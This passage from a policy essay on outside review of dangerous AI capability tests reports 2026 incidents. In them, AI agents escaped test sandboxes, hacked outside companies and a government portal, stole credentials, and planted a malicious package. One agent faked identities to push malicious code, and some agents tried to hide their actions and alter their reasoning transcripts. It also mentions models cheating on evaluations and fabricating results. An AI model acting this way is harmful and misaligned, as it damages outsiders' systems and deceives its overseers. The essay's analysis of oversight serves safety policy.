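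Flexibility has also produced improvements. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and one of them gave the trust its power to request outside review. The company also reports its own lapses. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of changes that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that some of the tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. It judged the added risk to be minimal and extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed work. The lapse was small and the explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic itself set the deadline, judged how much missing it mattered, and extended it.

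Internal checks also depend on a company keeping the people who carry them out. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Which experiments need a review of their own

The argument from numbers assumes that outsiders would have to approve every study. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach suggests a different approach. It first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from working on any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed these workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume, and wrote general requirements for isolation and monitoring. The deciding factor was what a model could reach, which is the same across many studies.

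Sorting experiments in this way leaves only a few that need individual attention:

| Experiment | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers, with no tools | Standing rule | The model can only produce text, so the main risk is a leak |
| Training a harmful trait into a small, weak model | Standing rule | The model lacks the ability to do much damage |
| Hacking tests on a sealed network that outsiders have already checked | Standing rule, with monitoring | A new review would mostly repeat the last one |
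| First use of a new test environment | Individual review | Nobody outside has looked for flaws in its isolation |
| Hacking tests with safeguards off and a live internet connection | Individual review | An agent could reach strangers' systems |
| A training run that the lab expects to produce a Critical ability | Individual review | Somebody could steal the weights, and such runs are rare |
| An uplift trial with hazardous biological material | Individual review | An accident could infect people outside the laboratory |

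If 15 of the 300 studies in the earlier example fell into the last four rows, a panel that took two days over each would need 30 days. Even at a week each, it could just about finish within the 110-day cycle. The real proportion might be higher, and a lab could publish it. On these numbers, labs could not get approval for every study, which few people propose, but they could get it for the few studies most likely to hurt someone.

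Putting an experiment in the right row is harder. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI thought its test environment was isolated, so it would have treated the evaluation as routine. The September escape happened after OpenAI had started to strengthen its isolation. A network that contains one model may not contain the next, so outside approval of a test environment should lapse when models become much better at hacking, even if the lab has not changed the network.

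### What self-policing missed

Reporting afterwards protects the public only if the lab took care beforehand and can work out what happened. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the AI policy think tank GovAI, doubt both. They have co-written a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, so they are hardly hostile to the industry. At a Washington briefing on 29 September, covered in *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), Chan said that models inside the labs had not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that running them with "cyber safeguards off" was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents.

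Chan didn't name a specific case, but OpenAI's test before the Hugging Face breach fits the description. In another case, Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the public versions' monitoring and classifiers when they broke into three companies.

OpenAI had a good reason to reduce the safeguards that would have hidden what its models could do. There was little to gain from leaving off monitoring, however, because a program that watches an agent and alerts staff need not lower the agent's score. Anthropic's tests lacked the usual monitoring, and OpenAI admits that its monitoring did not then cover every training run and test with tools. An outsider reading either plan might well have asked who was watching. These gaps in monitoring are stronger evidence against complete discretion than the missing refusals, which any serious reviewer would have accepted.

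The records may not be reliable either, so even an honest lab could publish a mistaken account. Manning said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hide what they had done and alter the transcripts of their reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable".

Thorsten Holz, a computer security researcher, makes a related criticism in *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*. He gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta credit for disclosing that their models had compromised other organisations, but argues that nobody outside the labs could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. That is slightly too strong, since Hugging Face itself disclosed an attack by an autonomous agent. But a victim sees only what happens on its own systems, so it cannot tell what the test was for or which safeguards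 the lab had switched off.

Outsiders also don't know how many tests went well. Three escapes in 3,000 tests would justify different rules from three escapes in 30. A lab could publish a yearly count of its tests, by type, without revealing how any of them worked.

Labs could fix some of these weaknesses and still make the decision themselves. Gomez and colleagues examine how a lab could set up an internal audit team that reports to the board, as is standard in listed companies and financial firms. Auditing a model's abilities is expensive, and the results go out of date quickly. Auditing who authorised a test and whether staff could override the rules is much cheaper and rarely delays research. In-house auditors create less security risk than outsiders but are less independent. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its policy's main procedures,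 though the review does not cover whether its decisions were good.

### Why labs cannot simply ask each other

In the United States, antitrust law is an obstacle to consulting rival labs, which have the most relevant expertise. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A lab can postpone a training run by itself without making an agreement, but if two labs decide together to postpone their runs, they have agreed to hold back competing products. Even exchanging training dates and expected capabilities could help labs coordinate releases.

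On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

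Subscribers who sue AI labs for colluding will probably need to cite more than public statements. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts suggesting an actual agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. But defending such a suit is expensive even for a company that wins, so a cautious lawyer may advise a lab against phoning a rival about next week's test.

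Amodei's waiver has limited support among specialists. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could help a lot with dangerous experiments. Regulators could say, for example, that labs may warn each other about a flaw in a common sandbox but may not agree on when to release a model. But guidance would not bind private plaintiffs such as the subscribers, which is presumably why a company would prefer a waiver.

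Labs could also consult through a third party. An assessor working inside two companies could judge both containment plans without showing either company the other's. The assessor would have to be careful, because courts can find an illegal agreement among competitors who coordinate through a shared partner. Telling a government avoids this problem, as Belfield argued. Antitrust law therefore makes it harder for labs to pool their judgement directly, but it is no reason to avoid independent experts or officials.

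### Four disputes about the facts

People who disagree about whom a lab should ask often disagree about values, such as how much consent matters. But they also disagree about four matters of fact:

1. Whether the experiments harm outsiders. If accidents are rare and mild, letting labs decide costs the public little. If they are common or serious, the people at risk have a much stronger claim to a warning, and perhaps to a say.
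2. Whether reviewers catch what insiders miss. A panel that approves whatever the lab's own staff would have approved adds only delay. The case for expert review depends on the answer, and so does any proposal that a government should approve experiments.
3. Whether communities can decide well. People may have a right to be heard even if they know little about AI, but a public veto would be dangerous if it mostly stopped the tests that protect them.
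4. Whether notice leaks capability. If a dozen people knowing about an experiment is enough to help a rival or a thief catch up, even confidential notice may be too risky. If a date and a containment plan give away very little, labs lose one of their best reasons for keeping quiet.

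## Whether the experiments themselves harm outsiders

Dangerous capability experiments can harm people who have no part in them. Between July and September 2026, four AI companies and one government institute acknowledged that models they were testing had reached outsiders' systems. The known damage is modest, but several victims learned of it only when the tester told them, in some cases months later.

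### Tests that reached real systems

The Hugging Face breach is the largest known case. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking puzzles called ExploitGym. The agents found flaws in an internal service that the test machines shared, reached the internet and looked for help with the puzzles. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR's outside investigation found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face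 over six days.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked the shared service offline. The security team repaired it and the tests resumed, but the people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating with each other. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

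OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins, and the company later found a fourth. In every case, the model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in tests built by an outside company, Irregular, had left the connection open.

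- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to enter that company's database.
- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the system was real.
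- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into third parties in January after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic notified the first three organisations on 27 July, about three months after the earliest of those break-ins. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything. The January victims waited at least six months to be told, because Anthropic did not find the relevant transcripts until August, when it was gathering material for METR's investigation. METR's outside review thus helped to uncover the January incident, though it came too late to prevent any of the break-ins.

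Meta's case also began when a test environment accidentally gave a model access to real systems, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

AISI's July test was different because the institute had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only an alert human prevented it.

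AISI wanted the agents to be able to download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI also had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI's security staff spotted the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI told GitHub, the platform where the agent had proposed the malicious code, before publishing its report on 4 August, and worked with GitHub to notify the users the agent had contacted.

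### The Medicare breach

The best-documented delay followed a breach in Australia. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days later, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it about a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute, its national cyber security coordinator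 and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

The direct harm was small. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said that the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Marles still called the delay utterly unacceptable, and with reason. Services Australia could not repair a flaw it did not know about, so for 83 days anyone else who found it could have used it. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reported that the agent may also have compromised three other government systems.

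The agent was working on an ordinary research task inside OpenAI, not a hacking test, and it lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing old evaluation and training runs, so the agent was probably in one of those rather than helping an employee with daily work, although the published timeline doesn't confirm this. Either way, a rule limited to dangerous capability experiments would probably not have covered it, because nobody appears to have been trying to bring out or measure a dangerous ability. A rule for every agent with internet access and reduced safeguards would have applied.

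In another case, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and the company confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan (2026). Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

### What would have changed the outcome

Expert review of containment would have helped more in these cases than the other three kinds of outside input, and a public announcement would have barely helped.

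| Incident | Public announcement | Expert review of containment | Notice to government | Consent from the system's owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No | Possibly, with access to internal records | Might have sped up the response | No, because nobody planned to reach it |
| Anthropic's four incidents | No | Very likely | No | For one company at most |
| AISI's July test | Unlikely | Likely, if reviewers could refuse | No, because a government body ran the test | Partly, from GitHub |
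| Medicare | No | Possibly, if the rule covered ordinary tasks | Only prompt notice afterwards | No, because nobody planned to reach it |

**Hugging Face.** Before the first test, an outside reviewer would have read a plan that described the machines as isolated, which OpenAI believed they were. By early July, agents had been on the internet without permission, and their activity had caused an outage. The test also included 198 puzzles, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. This was a warning too, because OpenAI found that agents stuck on seemingly impossible tasks tried increasingly risky methods. A reviewer who put these facts together before the tests resumed might have prevented the breach. But OpenAI's own incident leaders did not have all of them, so an outsider would have needed the kind of access that embedded assessors now get.

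A public announcement that OpenAI was running hacking tests on sealed machines would have given Hugging Face no particular reason to worry. OpenAI would not have asked for its consent either, since the plan did not involve Hugging Face. A careful reviewer might have listed Hugging Face as somewhere an escaped agent would go, because the agents were looking for answers to a benchmark and Hugging Face hosts benchmark data. But no reviewer could have identified the Modal customer in advance, since an agent found that customer's application by chance.

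Notifying a government of the test could have helped after the escape. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that OpenAI noticed only well after someone had contained the threat and alerted the FBI. If a federal agency had kept a list of ongoing hacking tests, investigators could have phoned the few companies on it as soon as Hugging Face reported an attack by an autonomous agent. Most of the damage to Hugging Face would have been done by then, but agents were still attacking OpenAI's network until 19 July, so even a call on 16 July would have helped OpenAI.

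Anthropic's incidents were the easiest to prevent. A reviewer could have found the open connection in minutes by trying to load a web page from the test machine. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. Reading the plan would not have been enough, because the written instructions said there was no internet access. Involving a second organisation was not enough either. Irregular specialises in this work, and the error arose from a misunderstanding between the two companies.

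Only one victim was easy to foresee. A web search for the fictional company's name would have turned up the real company, and Irregular could then have picked another name, which is simpler than asking for consent. The security company became a victim because its scanner automatically installed the malicious package, and the model had no indication that the company existed. Nobody could have warned the research model's 9,000 targets either, because nobody knew that it would be scanning the internet.

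A reviewer might also have asked how a model could stop a task it couldn't finish. Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders when it couldn't abort its task, and OpenAI blames the Hugging Face breach partly on difficult tasks that had no safe way to stop. A working way to stop would be easy for the tester to provide. The basic connection check would probably have caught Meta's problem as well, since its model also got online by accident.

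A connection check would have found nothing wrong in AISI's case, because the internet access was intentional. A reviewer would have had to challenge the decision to allow it, and by late July there were good grounds for doing so. On 21 July, AISI published a finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. AISI's agents began acting against real people four days later.

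Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July but did not publish its findings until 30 July, two days after AISI discovered its own incident. An immediate warning from one tester to another might have prevented more harm than a public notice. Such a warning need not mention commercial plans, so antitrust law should be less of an obstacle.

AISI's test is also the only case where asking an owner was realistic. Agents that need to download tools are likely to visit GitHub, so AISI could have agreed limits with GitHub and told it which accounts to watch. The maintainer whom the agent tried to deceive still would not have consented, but GitHub might have noticed the fake identities sooner.

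In the Medicare case, nobody planning a research task on health spending would have thought to warn Services Australia. If OpenAI had phoned the agency on 12 August, repairs could have begun a month earlier. A rule requiring notice within a day of discovery would have removed most of that 29-day delay. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach; only better monitoring could have done that. The agency also needs to improve how it handles urgent notices, since one can sit unread in an inbox that staff check once a day.

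### When the outsider runs the test

AISI's incident complicates the case that outside involvement makes experiments safer. AISI is an expert government body, independent of the labs, and the sort of organisation they might be asked to consult. As a trusted partner, it can also switch off protections that stay on for ordinary users. Irregular was also an outsider to Anthropic, so in five of the incidents (Anthropic's four and AISI's), an outside organisation had built or run the test environment.

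Each additional tester runs the model with its safeguards off in another place, on another set of machines that someone may configure badly. Giving outside evaluators longer and deeper access, as some propose, may well produce better evidence about the model's abilities, but it also gives the model more chances to reach other people's systems.

AISI responded faster than any of the companies. It noticed within three days, stopped the tests within an hour and published an account a week later, whereas OpenAI took 54 days to record the Medicare breach. AISI also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. An independent tester with no product to sell may find it easier to admit a mistake, but one incident is weak evidence for that.

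Outsiders who only check containment don't add this risk, because they rarely need to run the model. Outsiders who do run dangerous tests should face the same checks as a lab, so if OpenAI needs someone else to approve its network, AISI should too.

### What testers changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) announced that AISI could resume most of its evaluation work. AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run and reassessed how it designs tests. Staff must now justify giving a model internet access. The National Cyber Security Centre had supported the work, so this time another body was involved before the riskiest tests restarted. Anthropic has also set requirements for outside partners who want to run its unreleased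 models without cyber safeguards.

On 12 November, Australia published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance mainly for the senior leaders who authorise cyber tests. It covers, among other things, tests of models with reduced safeguards. It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools or network access, to give the agent short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. These steps would have addressed much of what went wrong in July. But testers do all of them in-house, and the guidance's list of key actions does not include warning anyone outside.

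The guidance also cautions against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards, and Anthropic's experience supports this. In July, the company thought Claude probably would not have gone online if its instructions had made clear which systems were part of the exercise. When it then replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence, Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack if there were clues that it had no authorisation. Mythos 5 kept attacking as the signs that it was on the real internet became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. A clear prompt might therefore have prevented one of these incidents but not the other.

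Testers also can't count on newer models to avoid harmful actions. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even 30% is far too high for a model with an open connection. AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

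People in the industry disagree about whether a realistic test needs the internet. Technology companies have kept dangerous software in isolated sandboxes for a generation. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, told Bloomberg that measuring a model's abilities means getting "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario", and he and others suggest that some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, thinks the argument is already over, since models are being tested online "intentionally or not".

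Lahav is right that a sealed test may make a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker can look up documentation and download tools. But Irregular's own misconfigurations exposed outsiders, and a realistic test does not always need a live connection. AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, but a tester can often put those tools on the sealed network beforehand. The way the tools are supplied also needs checking, because OpenAI's agents escaped through an internal service. The few tests that do need the live internet are among those that most deserve their own outside review.

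### Why there is no rate of harm

Nobody has counted all the dangerous capability experiments that labs and their partners run, so nobody can calculate how often these experiments harm outsiders. The available rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs (about one in 23,500), while AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 (about one in 12).

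Both figures are right, but they measure different things. Anthropic counted successful break-ins across many varied tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. AISI also counted unsuccessful attempts, in a single difficult exercise where every agent was online. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of AISI's ten bad runs. It took part in 43 runs, so about one in five of its runs were bad. These results suggest that the danger depends heavily on the model and the set-up, but they can't be used to calculate an average for the industry.

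Anthropic also revised its count, because its first search had missed the transcripts that contained the January incident. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no further case as serious as the four it knew about. This is the best evidence so far that severe incidents are rare at one company, but it depends on an automated search, and an earlier search of this kind had missed an incident.

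In May 2026, according to The Decoder, METR documented a broader set of 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These include fabricated results as well as sandbox escapes, so many of them may not have affected anyone outside the company.

Victims cannot fill the gap, because they often don't know that anything has happened. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a research scientist at the security company SentinelOne, told Bloomberg that there may be victims nobody has heard of. In all the known cases, an agent with computer tools accessed systems it should not have. These cases are little help in estimating how often thieves might steal a model's weights after a training run, or how often an uplift trial with biological material might go wrong. Such events could be much rarer and still do more harm than all the incidents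 of 2026 combined.

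## What gain-of-function review boards caught and missed

Biologists have worried for longer than AI labs about very unlikely accidents that could kill millions of people. Since 2017, the US government has reviewed some of the most dangerous experiments before funding them, so there is a record of what reviewers changed and which experiments never reached them. These experiments are a small part of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Most of that research poses no pandemic risk, but some makes a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease.

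### How review moved from publication to funding

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but about half of the people known to have caught it have died. In 2011, two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* describes their methods. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team combined a mutated surface protein from H5N1 with genes from the 2009 pandemic flu, and the hybrid became airborne after a few more mutations. At Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, Ron Fouchier's team passed a modified H5N1 from ferret to ferret until it spread by air, which took as few as five further mutations. Fouchier called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

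The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that someone could misuse, examined the experiments only when the papers were ready to publish. In December 2011 it recommended leaving out the details of the methods. In March 2012, after reading revised versions, it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's, and both appeared in full. The viruses already existed when the board first met about them, so its advice could affect who learned to make them but not whether one escaped from the laboratory.

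The government acted earlier the next time, after safety lapses in 2014. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) mistakenly sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. Weeks later, researchers found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a government cold room. That October, the White House paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. NIH identified 21 projects that included such work. The pause ended in December 2017, when NIH's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), adopted a review framework called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO).

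### How P3CO worked

P3CO applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen is one that is likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to make many of them seriously ill. It counts as enhanced if someone has made it more transmissible or more virulent. The framework left out pathogens as they occur in nature, and it exempted disease surveillance and vaccine development. A project went through five steps:

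1. A researcher applied for a grant, and scientific reviewers judged its merit.
2. If the funding agency wanted to support the project, its staff asked whether they could reasonably anticipate that it would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. If so, they referred it to a panel at HHS.
3. The panel asked whether the science was sound, whether the pathogen could credibly cause a pandemic, whether the benefits justified the risks, and whether a safer method would answer the same question. It also considered ethics, how the researchers would communicate their results, and whether the laboratory could work safely and respond to an accident.
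4. The panel sent the agency a recommendation, which was not binding.
5. The agency decided, wrote any conditions into the grant, and reported its decision to the panel and to the White House science office.

The panel's members were outside the laboratory, but according to its chair they were HHS officials, so they belonged to the same department as the agencies whose projects they reviewed. Those agencies also decided which projects the panel saw and whether to follow its advice.

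### Four projects in seven years

By July 2025, the panel had received four projects, all from NIH, and none went ahead as first proposed. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that researchers changed three or removed parts to make them acceptable, and that the fourth received no funding.

The first two projects, both on dangerous bird flu viruses, won funding in 2013 and then fell under the pause. The panel reviewed them in 2018, and NIH let them continue with the conditions the panel recommended, such as extra reporting. NIAID, NIH's infectious disease institute, referred the third project, also on influenza, in 2019. The panel judged it acceptable with additional safety measures, but NIAID recommended removing the enhanced-pathogen work, according to *Research Reviews*, the public record kept by ASPR, the HHS office that coordinates the panel. NIH then funded a version that used other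 methods. NIAID referred the last project in 2024 and funded no part of it.

The panel therefore improved some experiments, but the largest known reduction in risk, in the 2019 project, went beyond what the panel required. The panel's question about safer methods would also be a good one to ask AI testers, for example about the live internet connection in AISI's July hacking test.

The small number of referrals is hard to interpret. NIAID lets researchers change or drop the risky part of a project before it goes to the panel, so some proposals probably became safer without being counted. NIH officials told GAO that the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins on the government's dual-use list, which covers agents that someone could misuse. Most of that work would not create a pandemic virus. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's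 *Minimum Estimate of Number of Labs Influenza PPP Research Enterprise* (2019) found 17 papers from 14 laboratories, published between 2012 and late 2018, on the kinds of influenza research that it considered most worrying. These papers show that such experiments were more common than the panel's caseload suggests, but they aren't evidence of 17 missed referrals, because many of the studies began before P3CO existed and NIH did not necessarily pay for them.

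Delay is also hard to measure. The two bird flu projects were on hold from 2014 to 2018, mostly because of the pause. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at the University of Arizona, told Undark that colleagues working on coronaviruses or flu had stopped research for up to six months while reviewers assessed the risk. Since the panel handled only four projects, most of those waits presumably came from screening at lower levels.

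### What the panel never saw

The panel could review only what a funding agency sent it, and HHS never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people might read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". NIH officials thought the criteria were clear, yet NIAID had told its staff, in its own written guidance, to refer a project if in doubt.

The most disputed omission is a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH did not refer the grant to the review panel, because nobody had shown that the new bat viruses could infect people and NIH did not expect the experiments to make them more dangerous to humans. In October 2021, NIH told Congress that one of the engineered viruses had made mice sicker than the original did, and called the result unexpected. It also said these viruses were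 too distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19 to have been its source. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, argues that the panel should have reviewed the work. Whether or not NIH applied the definition correctly, a review system that relies on forecasts will miss experiments with surprising results.

The definition may also have been too narrow. The Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus* reported that NSABB warned in January 2023 that the emphasis on pathogens that are both highly transmissible and highly virulent could cause reviewers to overlook risky research. NSABB wanted to extend review to pathogens of moderate transmissibility or virulence and end the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work.

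HHS kept the panel's membership secret. It published neither the members' qualifications nor how they applied the criteria, so even GAO's auditors could not judge whether the panel had the right expertise. Officials said that staff had received threats because people thought they were involved in gain-of-function research. The threats are a good reason to withhold names, but HHS could still have said how many virologists or biosafety specialists sat on the panel. GAO recommended that HHS share this kind of information and define "reasonably anticipated", but HHS had done neither by December 2025.

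The largest gap was privately funded gain-of-function research. P3CO covered only applications for HHS funding, and White House officials could not tell GAO how much of this research had private funding. The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the possession of certain pathogens regardless of who funds the work. It requires laboratories to register, pass inspections and put staff through background checks.

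That programme also provides a rare example of voluntary advance notice changing the rules. In April 2021, an official at one institution told CDC about planned research that could make the Covid virus more dangerous. Seven months later, CDC added certain hybrids of the SARS and Covid viruses to the regulated list. The new entry did not cover hybrids of two Covid strains, such as the one Boston University researchers reported making in 2022.

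### The 2026 funding ban

The Biden administration issued a broader policy in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, it was due to take effect in May 2025. That month, President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and required a replacement policy within 120 days. The replacement came more than ten months late, in July 2026. *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, criticized the government for also missing the order's 1 November 2025 deadline for a strategy on research without federal funding.

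The United States Government (2026) eventually issued a policy that bans federal funding for research on any biological agent if the research aims at, achieves or seriously risks one of seven outcomes and the consequences for society could be grave. The outcomes include making the agent more transmissible, helping it evade vaccines or treatments, letting it infect new hosts, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Work that might produce such an outcome can receive federal funding only after a single government-wide board has reviewed it.

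Several provisions deal with the weaknesses of P3CO. Researchers must state in writing whether their project could be dangerous, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. The board must name its members and report publicly on its recommendations. If an experiment unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research, the researchers must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report it can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

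The board still only makes recommendations to the funding agency, and privately funded research remains mostly outside its oversight. Institutions that receive federal funds must report relevant privately funded work once a year. The policy "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funds to set up similar oversight, but doesn't require it. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would establish a Life Sciences Research Security Board with the power to approve or refuse projects, but that power would also be limited to federal funding.

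Scientists who want stricter oversight have doubts about the policy's wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long campaigned for tighter rules, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice (reported by the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said it was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. About half of the 40 projects suspended under the 2025 order concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Those projects stay suspended until agencies publish their guidance and set up the review process (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026).

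### Why the category is hard to define

The tuberculosis projects illustrate a problem with any broad rule, which is that it can also cover useful medical research. *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, 2023) used machine learning and expert checks to find about 7,000 papers, published between 2000 and mid-2022, describing work that strengthened or weakened a pathogen. Both kinds of work use the same techniques and often appear in the same study. About 24% of the papers related to vaccine development. Adapting a human virus to infect mice also counts as a gain of function, though researchers may do it to test a drug on the mice.

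Limiting the tools would not solve the problem either. About 21% of the papers used serial passage, which requires no gene-editing technology. Researchers transfer a pathogen from one animal or cell culture to the next and let it evolve, as Fouchier did. Schuerger and colleagues also found that researchers cannot always predict whether a change will make a pathogen more or less able to cause disease. Even Fouchier's virus apparently became less deadly as it gained the ability to spread by air, since none of the ferrets that caught it that way died.

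Virologists argue that broad rules stop useful work. In 2023, more than 100 of them signed a commentary listing benefits of the research, such as cancer treatments and evidence that bat coronaviruses threatened people. Ralph Baric, a virologist at the University of North Carolina, worries that restrictions will push research to countries with weaker oversight. Troy Sutton of Pennsylvania State University says that the ferret experiments showed researchers which viral protein to watch. When a new H5N1 virus has the relevant mutations, researchers prioritize it for vaccine development.

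Lipsitch replies that a virus may evolve differently in nature than in a laboratory, and that the H5N1 work produced nothing of use for drugs or vaccines. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said such research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. One thought it had caused the Covid-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", and the other seven could not point to any illness or outbreak that it had definitely caused.

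These experts were not a representative sample, but their even split matches the published literature, which GAO also found divided. Evaluations of AI models are more likely to be useful. Scientists who enhance a virus learn about something that may never evolve, whereas an elicitation study measures a model that already exists and that a company may soon release. Wrongly blocking an AI test is therefore more likely to leave a real danger undiscovered.

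### How AI experiments differ

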